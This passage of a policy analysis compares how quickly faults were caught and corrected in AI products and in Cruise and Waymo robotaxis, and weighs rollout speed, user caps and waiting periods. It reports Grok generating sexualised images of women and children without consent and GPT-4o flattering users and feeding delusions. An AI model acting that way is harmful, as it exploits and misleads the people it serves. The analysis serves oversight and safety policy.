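Conger and colleagues reached a lower figure by a different method. They ran two AI models on 525,000 images from the first week of January, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women. Much of the gap arises because the reporters counted only images of women. The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reports that almost two million of the center's three million images showed women, which is close to the reporters' figure. The agreement is reassuring because Musk had sued the center in 2023 over its research on X, and readers might suspect it of favoring a high number. A court dismissed the suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

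The best evidence on consent comes from *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), the first analysis published by AI Forensics. It covers 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. About 95% were replies, and nearly all of those came from someone other than the original poster. Common words in the image requests included "her", "remove" and "bikini". Many of the images were therefore probably made by altering a stranger's photo without permission. The share of such images can't be calculated from these reply figures, because they cover all the posts. Only about a quarter or more of the posts asked for an image, and the rest included ordinary questions.

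Bouchaud also examined 20,000 images from the same week. Of these, 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and only 6% showed public figures that the software recognised, so most of the people pictured were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. Nobody has published a count of the different people in the three million images.

Grok's faults were common enough to show up in small samples. If 0.5% of images were sexualised pictures of children, as in the center's sample, a random check of 1,000 images would have had a better than 99% chance of including at least one. xAI could have found the problem this way on the first day, so waiting for more evidence cannot explain why the first restriction took 11 days.

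#### What the restrictions changed

Grok posted about 270,000 sexualised images a day, by the center's average. Ofcom (2026) contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting British users. At that rate, Grok would have posted about a million more images in those four days. X introduced its first restriction on the day of the deadline, or on 8 January by the reporters' account, so Ofcom's pressure may have contributed.

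That restriction still let paying users generate images. AI Forensics found that verified accounts, which it treats as paying ones, made 22% of the images before the change and nearly all of them afterwards. If those accounts had continued at the same rate, Grok would still have posted more than 100,000 images a day, about three times the average for the nine days before Musk's post. OpenAI had also limited its image generator to paying users at first, because it was short of machines. Both limits reduced the number of images but did not make individual images safer.

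The mid-January restrictions addressed the fault more directly. The share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing fell from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January, according to AI Forensics. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then no longer fulfilled most requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

xAI did not apply the same restrictions to Grok's own app and website, as Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* also notes. AI Forensics examined about two thousand conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. Users can make such images there in private, so outsiders cannot count them as they did on X. Some of the misuse may simply have moved to a place where it was harder to see.

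Stopping new images did not remove those already posted. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in the center's sample were still accessible on X. Even after X removed a post, anyone with the picture's direct address could still view it.

Nobody has documented a full correction. In June 2026, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that WIRED had found explicit fakes of well-known women still on Grok's platform. xAI removed those fakes. Their presence is evidence of poor moderation five months later, though hosting an old image is a different failure from making a new one. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) also cites Reuters tests in which Grok made sexualised images even after users said the people shown had not consented. The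 article is from October but doesn't date the tests, so they are weak evidence of how Grok behaved that month.

xAI seems to have had few people to prevent any of this. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million in the last quarter of that year. Vergnolle argues that the safeguards were missing by choice, because the company put speed and edginess first. The apology of 28 December and Musk's post three days later are consistent with that view. OpenAI did not recognise the flattery in GPT-4o until after its release and then reversed it within two days. xAI had clear signs of the problem before 29 December and took more than two weeks to restrict it, so most of its correction time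 went on deciding to act.

#### Checks before a change to an existing product

British and European law already require platforms like X to assess certain risks before changing their services. Ofcom is investigating whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes, as Britain's Online Safety Act requires. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a similar inquiry into whether X sent the Commission a report on the risks of Grok's features before introducing them.

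Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual reports under the Digital Services Act assessed Grok, although Grok was part of the platform. One of the reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. According to AI Forensics, X did acknowledge that generative AI in general was a significant source of risk.

These duties are much weaker than the rules for robotaxis in California, where the DMV must approve certain changes before companies make them. X had to assess the risks itself, but neither law made it wait for a regulator's answer before switching the feature on. The regulators could only investigate afterwards. In October 2026, nine months after it began, Ofcom's inquiry reached the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law. The Commission's inquiry was still open in early December. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect the same week,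 eleven months after X had restricted the feature.

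## How long robotaxi faults took to notice and correct

Robotaxi faults have reached far fewer people than the faults in ChatGPT and Grok, but they have still taken companies weeks or months to correct. Some corrections have not lasted. Four cases have a public record detailed enough to date each step. One was at Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, and three were at Waymo.

In most of these cases, the company kept its cars away from places where the fault could do harm before it had a fix. This reduces exposure immediately but leaves the fault in the software, so correction time ends only when the dangerous behaviour stops for good.

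### What operators must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, does not license robotaxis before they enter service. It relies on companies' reports and can investigate or order a recall afterwards. A 2021 standing order requires operators of driverless cars to report crashes, and since an amendment in June 2025 they have had five days to report the more serious ones, including any in which a car hits a pedestrian. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed its formal report on the fifth day.

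That duty covers only crashes. If a robotaxi drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anything, the company does not have to file a crash report, and NHTSA may learn of it from the news. This happened in 2025, when media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation titled *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025).

Companies must also report a safety defect within five working days of determining that it exists. The filing gives the number of vehicles involved, a chronology and the remedy. A software recall is one of these filings, with new software as the remedy. Waymo owns all its robotaxis, so it has no customers to notify and can install the software itself, often without taking a car out of service.

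Waymo has often filed a recall after installing the remedy, so the date of a recall is a poor guide to when a company fixed a fault. For example, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May 2025, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles over software older than its November 2024 release. In the school-bus, flood and first work-zone recalls, Waymo filed six to eight working days after its Safety Board decided on a recall. Either it narrowly missed the filing deadline or it counts the deadline from a later point.

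### Cruise and the pedestrian in San Francisco

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 October | A car with a human driver hits a pedestrian and throws her in front of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hits her, stops, and then drags her about 20 feet while pulling over |
| 3 October | Cruise meets officials of the California DMV, who do not learn of the dragging |
| 13 October | The DMV receives the full video |
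| 16 October | NHTSA opens an investigation into how Cruise's cars behave near pedestrians |
| 24 October | The DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits |
| 26 October | Cruise stops its driverless service in the rest of the country |
| 7 November | Cruise recalls 950 vehicles |

The robotaxi could hardly have avoided hitting the woman, but its response to the crash was faulty. Its software classified the crash as a side impact and pulled the car over out of traffic, as it usually would after a minor collision. To correct this, Cruise made its cars stay where they were after a crash of this kind.

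Cruise estimated that, without the new software, a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A test of 50,000 miles would almost certainly miss a fault that rare. Waymo's cars now drive 6 million miles a week, and at that rate such a crash would occur once every two to 17 weeks.

Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the morning after the collision, but the DMV did not. According to the DMV, the video it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and nobody from Cruise mentioned that the car had moved again. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had meant to show the whole video but had connection problems, and never told the officials what they might have missed. Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over them.

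The DMV spent 11 of the 22 days before the suspension without the most important fact about the crash. During that time, Cruise's cars kept carrying passengers with the same software. The delay caused no further reported harm, but with a fault this rare and fewer than a thousand cars, none was likely even if nobody had acted.

A California State Assembly document records that Cruise lost its permits to deploy and test driverless cars. It never resumed public driverless rides, and General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024. The new software was therefore never tested in a driverless taxi service.

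### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo designed its software to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software then sometimes treated a Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while children could still be crossing. Waymo gave this cause and most of the dates below in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

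| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | The August release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | In the first known event, a car slows to 5 mph and then passes a bus |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | Waymo's Field Safety Committee decides to install a fix outside the normal release schedule |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
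| 2 December | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin, Texas |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo took 56 days from the first known event to finish installing the fix. It spent 38 of those days recognising the pattern, finding the cause and deciding to act. Checking the new software took another six days, and installing it took 12, because Waymo updated the cars in batches. Updating in batches guards against a faulty fix, but it leaves some cars with the old fault for longer. The last of the 12 traffic citations that Waymo linked to the fault came on 14 November, three days before Waymo finished the installation.

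Violations continued, with the Austin school district reporting five in November and another on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Some of the five may have involved cars still waiting for the fix, but the one on 1 December came two weeks after the last car had received it. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off children, The Robot Report noted. Waymo refused because it believed its recent fixes were good enough, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

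The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, gave a preliminary account of the January event in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026). The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

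The January error came from a person, who gave the wrong answer while the car waited. The recalled software had caused a different error, making cars drive on to avoid blocking a bus. Waymo may well have removed the cause it identified in October, but the person's wrong answer exposed the children at the kerb to the same danger.

NHTSA's new query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. The rate of incidents could still have fallen sharply, because Waymo's cars ran with the fix for nearly a year and with the faulty release for only about two months. But an effective fix should have left very few incidents, and NHTSA described the overall number as large.

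Waymo has replied that it has had no citations since March 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging but limited evidence, because few school buses run in the summer and a car can pass a bus without being cited. The Austin buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, and a district without them would miss most violations. More than 13 months after the first known event, NHTSA still did not accept that the fault was fixed.

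### Waymo and flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and drove in anyway. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high. It also temporarily suspended its San Antonio service, according to TTNews.

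The Safety Board decided on a recall four days later. Waymo filed the recall, which covers 3,791 vehicles, on 6 May (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). This was the fastest case here from the first event to a restriction and a recall.

Waymo's cars had further trouble with floodwater in Atlanta in May, when the restriction was already in place. Limits tied to the weather work only if the company can predict where water will collect, and a heavy storm can flood a road that has never flooded before. The software could still detect deep water and fail to stop for it.

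Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the recall. In its reply, NHTSA listed the limits as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the permanent one. The recall covers software going back to March 2022. If the weakness was there from the start, it went unnoticed for four years, and Waymo's same-day response was only a small part of the total correction time.

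### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

Waymo has tried to correct this fault several times. The dates up to July come from the amended version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Waymo's cars drive past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, once on the first date and five times on the second |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving |
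| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into lanes with active construction in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall |
| 16–29 June | Waymo installs new software |
| 17 June | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to resume freeway driving |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight more closed-lane events |
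| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | The California DMV bars Waymo from the state's freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files a second recall, covering 4,488 vehicles |

After the Phoenix events, Waymo kept the restriction only until it had better procedures for learning about and responding to planned closures. Those procedures would have done little about the next failure, in the Bay Area. There, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding some other hazard, so it steered the car between the cones. Waymo then rewrote the software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be inside one. It also gave remote workers more ways to help a car that had entered one.

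Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June, about a month before freeways returned to its regular service, so the earliest trips were probably tests without paying riders. The new failures that Waymo later reported started on 1 October.

On 6 November Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered coned-off lanes. The dates are slightly uncertain because the DMV dated an incident with three cars on Route 101 to 5 November, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). If this was the same incident and the DMV's date is right, it happened before the update and doesn't show that the update failed. Waymo's date is more credible, since the company had no reason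 to make its own update look worse.

The DMV also cited an incident on Interstate 280 where a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. According to Paoletto's summary, the DMV concluded that the danger remained "despite corrective actions and restrictions". The DMV announced the ban on 17 November, six days after it took effect.

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane events behind the November recall, and that Waymo was still working on a remedy. Waymo filed another recall that day, following a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. A Waymo had followed the officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished installing a fix for that fault on 6 November, nearly two weeks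 before the recall. By then, almost seven months after the first known entry into a closed freeway lane, the closed-lane fault still had no lasting fix.

### Restricting where the cars drive

A robotaxi company decides in advance on which roads, in what weather and at what hours its cars may operate without a driver. When a fault appears, the company can narrow these conditions and keep the service running elsewhere. It can do this within hours by changing the maps and dispatch rules, before anyone understands why the software failed. Waymo did so on the day of the San Antonio flood and one day after the Bay Area incidents.

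A partial stop works better the more closely its boundary matches the danger. Freeways are easy to mark on a map, but flooded areas change as rain falls. If Waymo's own dates are right, its attempt on 6 November to reduce exposure to closed lanes while still using freeways failed within days. A wide restriction loses more business than a narrow one but depends less on the company's ability to predict where the fault will appear.

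A fairly good boundary was available for school buses. They pick up and drop off children at known times on known routes, and the Austin district asked Waymo only to pause at those times. Waymo would have lost some morning and afternoon rides, but the pause would have prevented the violation of 12 January, which happened at 7:55 a.m. Waymo instead relied on a fix that had been in all the cars for less than three weeks when it announced the recall, and the violations continued.

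Regulators can also impose partial stops. The DMV's freeway ban applies to Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The ban lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Tests with a safety driver use a different permit, so Waymo can apparently still use them to check how new software handles cones. A complete stop would also prevent Waymo from gathering evidence that a fix works. Under California's new rules, a company whose cars ignore an emergency order to leave an area risks permit restrictions or a suspension, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

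Partial stops may also make companies more willing to report faults. Cruise lost its whole driverless business in California over one crash and how it reported that crash. A company that expects to lose only its freeway trips has less reason to hide a problem. Waymo's record since April fits this, but one company's behaviour is weak evidence, and Waymo also had Cruise's example to learn from.

### Few people exposed, but slow fixes

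| Fault | First known event to first restriction | First known event to recall filing | Vehicles recalled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, dragging | 22 days | 36 days | 950 | Driverless service never resumed |
| Waymo, school buses | No restriction | 79 days | 3,067 | Fix installed after 56 days, but under federal review a year later |
| Waymo, floods | Same day | 16 days | 3,791 | Final remedy still in development at the time of filing |
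| Waymo, closed lanes | At least 9 days | 67 days | 3,871 | Fix installed after 79 days, but similar events from October |

Because robotaxi fleets had grown slowly, each fault had few chances to do harm. If incidents rise in proportion to the number of cars, the 20,000 cars that Waymo reportedly wants would have had about 78 school-bus citations instead of 12, and about 49 closed-lane events in October and November instead of 11. Growth was also modest while the school-bus problem remained unsettled, with Waymo's count of recalled vehicles rising by 46% between December 2025 and November 2026.

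Small fleets made the faults less frequent, but a fault could still cause serious harm. Cruise had fewer than a thousand cars, and its fault still left a woman with severe injuries. Waymo was partly lucky that the car in San Antonio was empty and that no worker was in the path of the cars that drove through the cones. Bad software could also spread quickly. The August 2025 release reached most of Waymo's cars within about four weeks.

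Lasting fixes were slow even though fleets grew slowly, and slow growth may have made some faults slower to notice. Waymo gave between two and four million rides in the about nine weeks when the faulty release was in wide use, and received one school-bus citation for every 190,000 to 340,000 rides. At that rate, a service limited to 1,000 rides a day would have received one citation every six to 11 months, and its engineers would have needed years to see the pattern that Waymo's recognised in October.

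Waymo's June software did not stop its cars from entering freeway construction zones, and it is unclear from Waymo's figures whether it helped. The company reported 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days to 9 November, or roughly 30% fewer per car after allowing for the larger fleet. But the events came in clusters, with seven cars on a single day in May, so one more construction site could have erased the difference. Waymo had also restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and its filing mentions "other events" without counting them.

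Waymo updated the software on its whole fleet in about two weeks both times, but finding every cause of a dangerous behaviour took far longer. Each correction removed a cause that Waymo had already seen. Cars entered closed lanes because the software missed a sign on a ramp, misjudged a row of cones or gave priority to another hazard. They passed school buses because of a faulty prediction and then because of a mistaken answer from Michigan.

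Waymo also could not fix the flood and closed-lane faults by returning to an earlier version. OpenAI could undo the flattery in GPT-4o in about a day because the previous version flattered users less. The school-bus fault also arrived with a particular release, and Waymo had a fix in every car within two months of the first known event. But the flood recall and the June recall both cover software going back to March 2022. An older version would have driven into the water too, so Waymo had to develop a capability that no earlier version had.

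## Whether fast exposure leaves too little time to learn

Robotaxi companies took weeks or months to fix faults that had reached few people, while AI developers have given faulty features and updates to millions of people within days. The argument that AI products spread too fast for anyone to learn from their faults has four premises:

1. Some faults show only when people use a product.
2. Noticing a fault and fixing it take time.
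3. A company should wait that long before it widens exposure again.
4. AI companies often widen exposure sooner.

If a fault is hidden and slow to correct, and the company widens use early, the fault harms many people before the company has applied what it learned from the first cases. There is good evidence for all three conditions. Whether a company should wait is less clear, because wide use can itself reveal a fault.

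### Faults that only use reveals

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute describes a tool that the hospital software company Epic built to predict which patients would develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of the clues it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. That clue was in the test data, but it doesn't help on a ward because a warning has to come before the treatment.

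Somebody could have caught Epic's mistake by checking the list of inputs. Faults that depend on how people choose to use a product are harder to foresee. OpenAI started giving outside developers access to its language models in June 2020 and reported about two years later that misuse often took different forms from those it had feared most. Narayanan and Kapoor describe similar surprises in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Most observers did not expect AI companions to become so common, or flattering chatbots to feed people's delusions. Many had expected AI to manipulate elections, which had not happened when the two wrote in 2025.

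Some faults reach the public after the company has already seen signs of them, though. xAI had clear signs that people were using Grok to undress strangers before it made image editing easier, and some of OpenAI's testers had said that the flattering version of GPT-4o felt wrong. More time would have helped in those cases only if the companies had used it to act on what they already knew.

### Correction time and the pace of release

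OpenAI took about three days to notice the flattery in GPT-4o and two more to restore the old version, while Waymo took months to correct some of its faults. More staff, better monitoring or more users can shorten part of this time, but some harms develop slowly. If it takes three months to become dependent on a chatbot, a developer cannot see it happen in a one-week trial, even with a hundred million users.

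Frequent updates also make it harder for OpenAI to trace a harm to the version that caused it. OpenAI was releasing a major update to GPT-4o about every ten weeks, so a harm that took 90 days to appear would show up after the next update had replaced that version.

AI companies often widen access to a product before they have had time to learn from its use. OpenAI rolled out the GPT-4o update in about a day, opened its image generator to free users within a week, and launched ChatGPT without a waiting list. In one exception, Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public for about two months in 2026.

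### When waiting reduces harm

A simple model shows when speed matters. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose a product has v exposures a day, and a fault causes harm with probability p in each of them. The company notices the fault after k harms and then needs R days to act. The fault causes pv harms a day, so noticing it takes k/(pv) days. Another pvR harms follow while the company works on the fix, which gives

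total harm = k + pvR.

Suppose a fault does harm in one in a million exposures (p), the company notices it after ten harms (k), and the fix takes another five days (R). At 10,000 exposures a day, the fault does harm once every 100 days on average, so the company takes about 1,000 days to notice it and can expect 0.05 further harms before the fix. At 10 million exposures a day, the company notices after about one day and can expect 50 further harms before the fix.

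The larger product has a thousand times as many exposures a day but causes only six times as much harm in total, 60 cases compared with 10. Its users also get the fix in under a week, compared with nearly three years for the smaller product's users. Each use is equally risky in both products, and the larger one has done six times as much useful work by the time it is fixed.

Now suppose that the harm takes 90 days to appear, however many people use the product. During those 90 days, the fault causes about 0.9 cases at 10,000 exposures a day and 900 at 10 million. Writing L for the delay, the total becomes

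total harm = k + pv(L + R).

| | 10,000 exposures a day | 10 million exposures a day |
|---|---|---|
| Harm visible at once: days to notice | 1,000 | 1 |
| Harm visible at once: total cases | about 10 | 60 |
| Harm visible after 90 days: days to notice | 1,090 | 91 |
| Harm visible after 90 days: total cases | about 11 | 960 |

Faster exposure helps when the company is still waiting for enough cases to reveal a pattern, but hurts when the cases already exist and nobody can see them yet. The harm done before the company has enough cases equals the harm done afterward when daily exposures are v = k/(p(L + R)). With these numbers, that is 2 million exposures a day for the immediate harm and about 105,000 for the delayed one. A company well below that level can grow and learn much sooner while doing little extra harm. Well above it, doubling the exposures nearly doubles the harm and brings the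 discovery forward by only hours or days.

The model's figure of 900 cases in 90 days is based on steady use. If exposures started at 10 million a day and doubled every 36 days, roughly as ChatGPT's users did between its first and second months, the fault would cause about 2,400 cases in the same period.

It also assumes that the company hears about every case. If people report only one immediate harm in 100, ten reports mean 1,000 harms. The larger product would reach that number in 100 days, and the smaller one in 274 years. Many faults would never be noticed in a small trial, which is a strong argument for wide use. But wide use won't reveal a harm if the company counts it as a success, as OpenAI did when users in its GPT-4o trial liked being flattered.

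Having many users is also less helpful for finding faults that someone has to search for deliberately. A few skilled researchers may find a way around a model's safeguards that millions of ordinary users would never discover by accident.

A pause can combine the advantages of wide and narrow exposure. Suppose the larger product ran for one day, caused its ten delayed harms and then stopped. The company would still discover the fault on day 91, but the total would be 10 cases instead of 960. Few companies would withdraw a popular product for three months, and a single day's use would not reveal a harm that builds up through repeated use. A company could instead let the first group of users continue and admit nobody else until the 90 days were over.

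The claim that companies should wait before widening exposure is therefore too broad. Waiting is most useful when a harm is slow to appear, or so severe that even a short repair period would allow too many cases. When a fault is common, minor and immediately noticed by users, waiting mostly delays the fix.

### OpenAI's case for learning through public release

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contrasts two views of how AI will develop. If AI that can transform the world arrived in one sudden jump, developers could only practise for that moment, and they would treat today's systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI says it took this approach to GPT-2, a 2019 language model that it at first withheld for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and believes developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one.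 It therefore holds that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Releasing each system shows how people use and misuse it, gives society time to adapt and brings the benefits sooner.

There is a strong case that fast exposure helps developers learn about harms that show up only with many users, because ChatGPT's users run into rare errors that no laboratory test is large enough to find. Developers can also learn from a mistake with less harm when the model is weak than when it is strong.

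But the steps OpenAI describes are increases in what its models can do, and a small increase in ability can bring a huge increase in exposure, as it did with the flattering GPT-4o. OpenAI acknowledged this afterwards, writing that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". Learning from each system also works only if the company learns the lessons before the next release, and its general case for public release includes no minimum time between releases.

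Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, praised most of the company's document but accused OpenAI of rewriting history. The history of GPT-2 supports his accusation. OpenAI published increasingly large versions of the model during 2019, so its early caution was part of a gradual release rather than an alternative to one.

OpenAI says that if a model's risks outweighed its benefits, the company might test the model in a secure setting, limit it to trusted users, or release only tools that the model had helped to develop.

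### Collingridge's dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the underlying problem in a 1980 book. He argued that people can control a technology in its early stages, but know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

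According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, the dilemma arises because a technology's effects usually become evident only as people turn it into products, use it on a large scale and build their social and economic lives around it. Waymo took years to go through these steps. A new chatbot feature can reach a hundred million users in a week, so it may become hard to change before anyone has evidence of harm.

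Collingridge's claim that late control is costly and slow fits hosted software less well, because the developer can replace the model in its own data centres. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o in about 24 hours. The drawbacks of such a change are mostly social and commercial. OpenAI noted after the rollback that many people now depended on its models in their daily lives, and a company that withdraws a model also loses revenue and annoys its customers.

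Genus and Stirling think that people who cite Collingridge often reduce his advice to watching for errors and choosing technologies that are easy to correct. He also recommended keeping several technical options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. He thought a system of many small units was easier to change than one with a few large units that need expensive, specialised infrastructure. Chatbot developers keep an option open if they have an older version ready to run, but they do badly on unit size because a single model may answer hundreds of millions of people and expose them all to the same faults.

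Collingridge's work also suggests a way to learn without exposing anybody. Genus and Stirling write that knowledge of similar decisions may be enough to avoid big mistakes, even when people still know little about the new technology itself. For example, once OpenAI published its account of GPT-4o, any developer could learn from it that training a model on users' approval may make it flatter them.

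### Whether slow adoption leaves enough time

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people come to rely on AI slowly even when they sign up quickly, and the survey evidence on work hours supports them. If they are right, there may be more time to learn than sign-ups suggest. They also argue that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, which gives users, companies and governments many chances to step in. Because the social effects of AI are hard to predict, they want institutions that can react quickly to surprises instead of trying to prevent all harm.

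*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay, disputes much of this. It compares AI to social media, search engines and smartphones, which took off in years rather than decades. It also points out that surveys of adults miss AI used through other companies' software, and probably miss the heaviest individual users. Its most relevant point for safety is that slow adoption by institutions reflects the institutions rather than AI.

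Slow adoption may not help regulators keep up, because they are institutions too. If a hospital needs ten years to reorganise its work around AI, a health regulator may need just as long to learn how to supervise it. Regulators have often been slower than the products they oversee. Ofcom took nine months to reach the stage of deciding whether X had broken the law over Grok, and NHTSA was still questioning Waymo's school-bus fix a year after the company installed it.

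Slow change in workplaces also does little to protect people from harm in their personal use of AI, because they can start confiding in a chatbot every night without needing an employer, a budget or a training course. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is convincing for harms that require an organisation to hand over important decisions to AI, but much weaker for emotional dependence, which was among the developments that surprised observers.

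### Harms that a rollback cannot undo

Restoring an old version of an AI product stops new exposures to a fault, but people who have become dependent on a chatbot may remain so, and a sudden change in its personality may distress them. Copied outputs also stay in circulation. For example, X was still hosting some of Grok's sexualised images of children after it restricted the feature that produced them.

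Downloaded models are even harder to correct. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can save them and run the model without the developer's help. OpenAI says that developers considering sharing weights should think about how a malicious person might modify the model. If a tenth of the 10 million daily exposures in the illustration above came from downloaded copies that nobody updated, the fault would keep causing about one harm a day after the developer had fixed its own version.

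Most exposures to AI are far less dangerous than a car ride, which is a good reason not to apply robotaxi rules to every chatbot update. Fifty further harms could be fifty spoiled dinners or fifty people who stop taking their medicine. Waiting months to prevent the spoiled dinners would make no sense if the update also helped millions of people. A company could apply its strictest limits to conversations about subjects like medicine and release the rest of the product quickly, much as Waymo kept its cars off freeways while it served other streets.

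A company that voluntarily holds back a model loses customers to rivals that do not, though everyone benefits from what it learns. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it said its priority had been to release it safely "as soon as we could, even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". The company was also in a close race with OpenAI to sell shares to the public, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic released a worse product rather than delay it, which is evidence that competition affects timing even at a company willing to weaken its product for safety. If a rule made all developers wait, each would lose fewer customers by waiting.

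### User caps

The simplest way to gain time to learn about a new version is to limit how many people can use it. Developers already do this for reasons unrelated to evidence of harm. OpenAI limited use of its image generator at launch because it was short of computing capacity. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only the first two weeks and charge extra after that, because it could not predict demand.

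A daily cap on exposures, meant to leave time to learn, would depend on how long a harm takes to appear. For the invented fault that appears after 90 days, a cap of 105,000 exposures a day would limit the total to about 20 cases instead of 960. A company whose product handles three billion messages a day would use the new version for about one message in 28,500, and would notice the fault after roughly 185 days. A cap of a million a day would shorten that to 100 days but raise the total to about 105 cases.

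Everyone outside the capped group has to wait for the improvements, which is a loss if the new version gives better medical answers or is safer in other ways. The developer has to run two versions at once. It also has to choose the first users at random and keep the same people in the group, because a harm that takes three months to develop won't appear if each person uses the new version for only a week. Those users bear the risk for everybody else, so they should know they are part of a trial.

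An automatic pause would be a looser kind of cap. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading is thought to have contributed, led to "circuit breakers", rules that halt trading when prices move too sharply. An AI developer could likewise promise to pause a rollout when serious complaints passed a set level. This would have few drawbacks if the level were well chosen, but it works only for harms that people recognise and report. If the level were too low, a few false complaints could block a good release.

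### Minimum waiting times

A fixed wait takes the decision away from managers who want to launch. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) proposed one for new models used inside AI companies. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact version of the model. For a set number of days afterward, the developer's staff could use that version only for safety testing. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because more capable models have problems that take longer to surface, such as those involving memory, long tasks or many copies working together.

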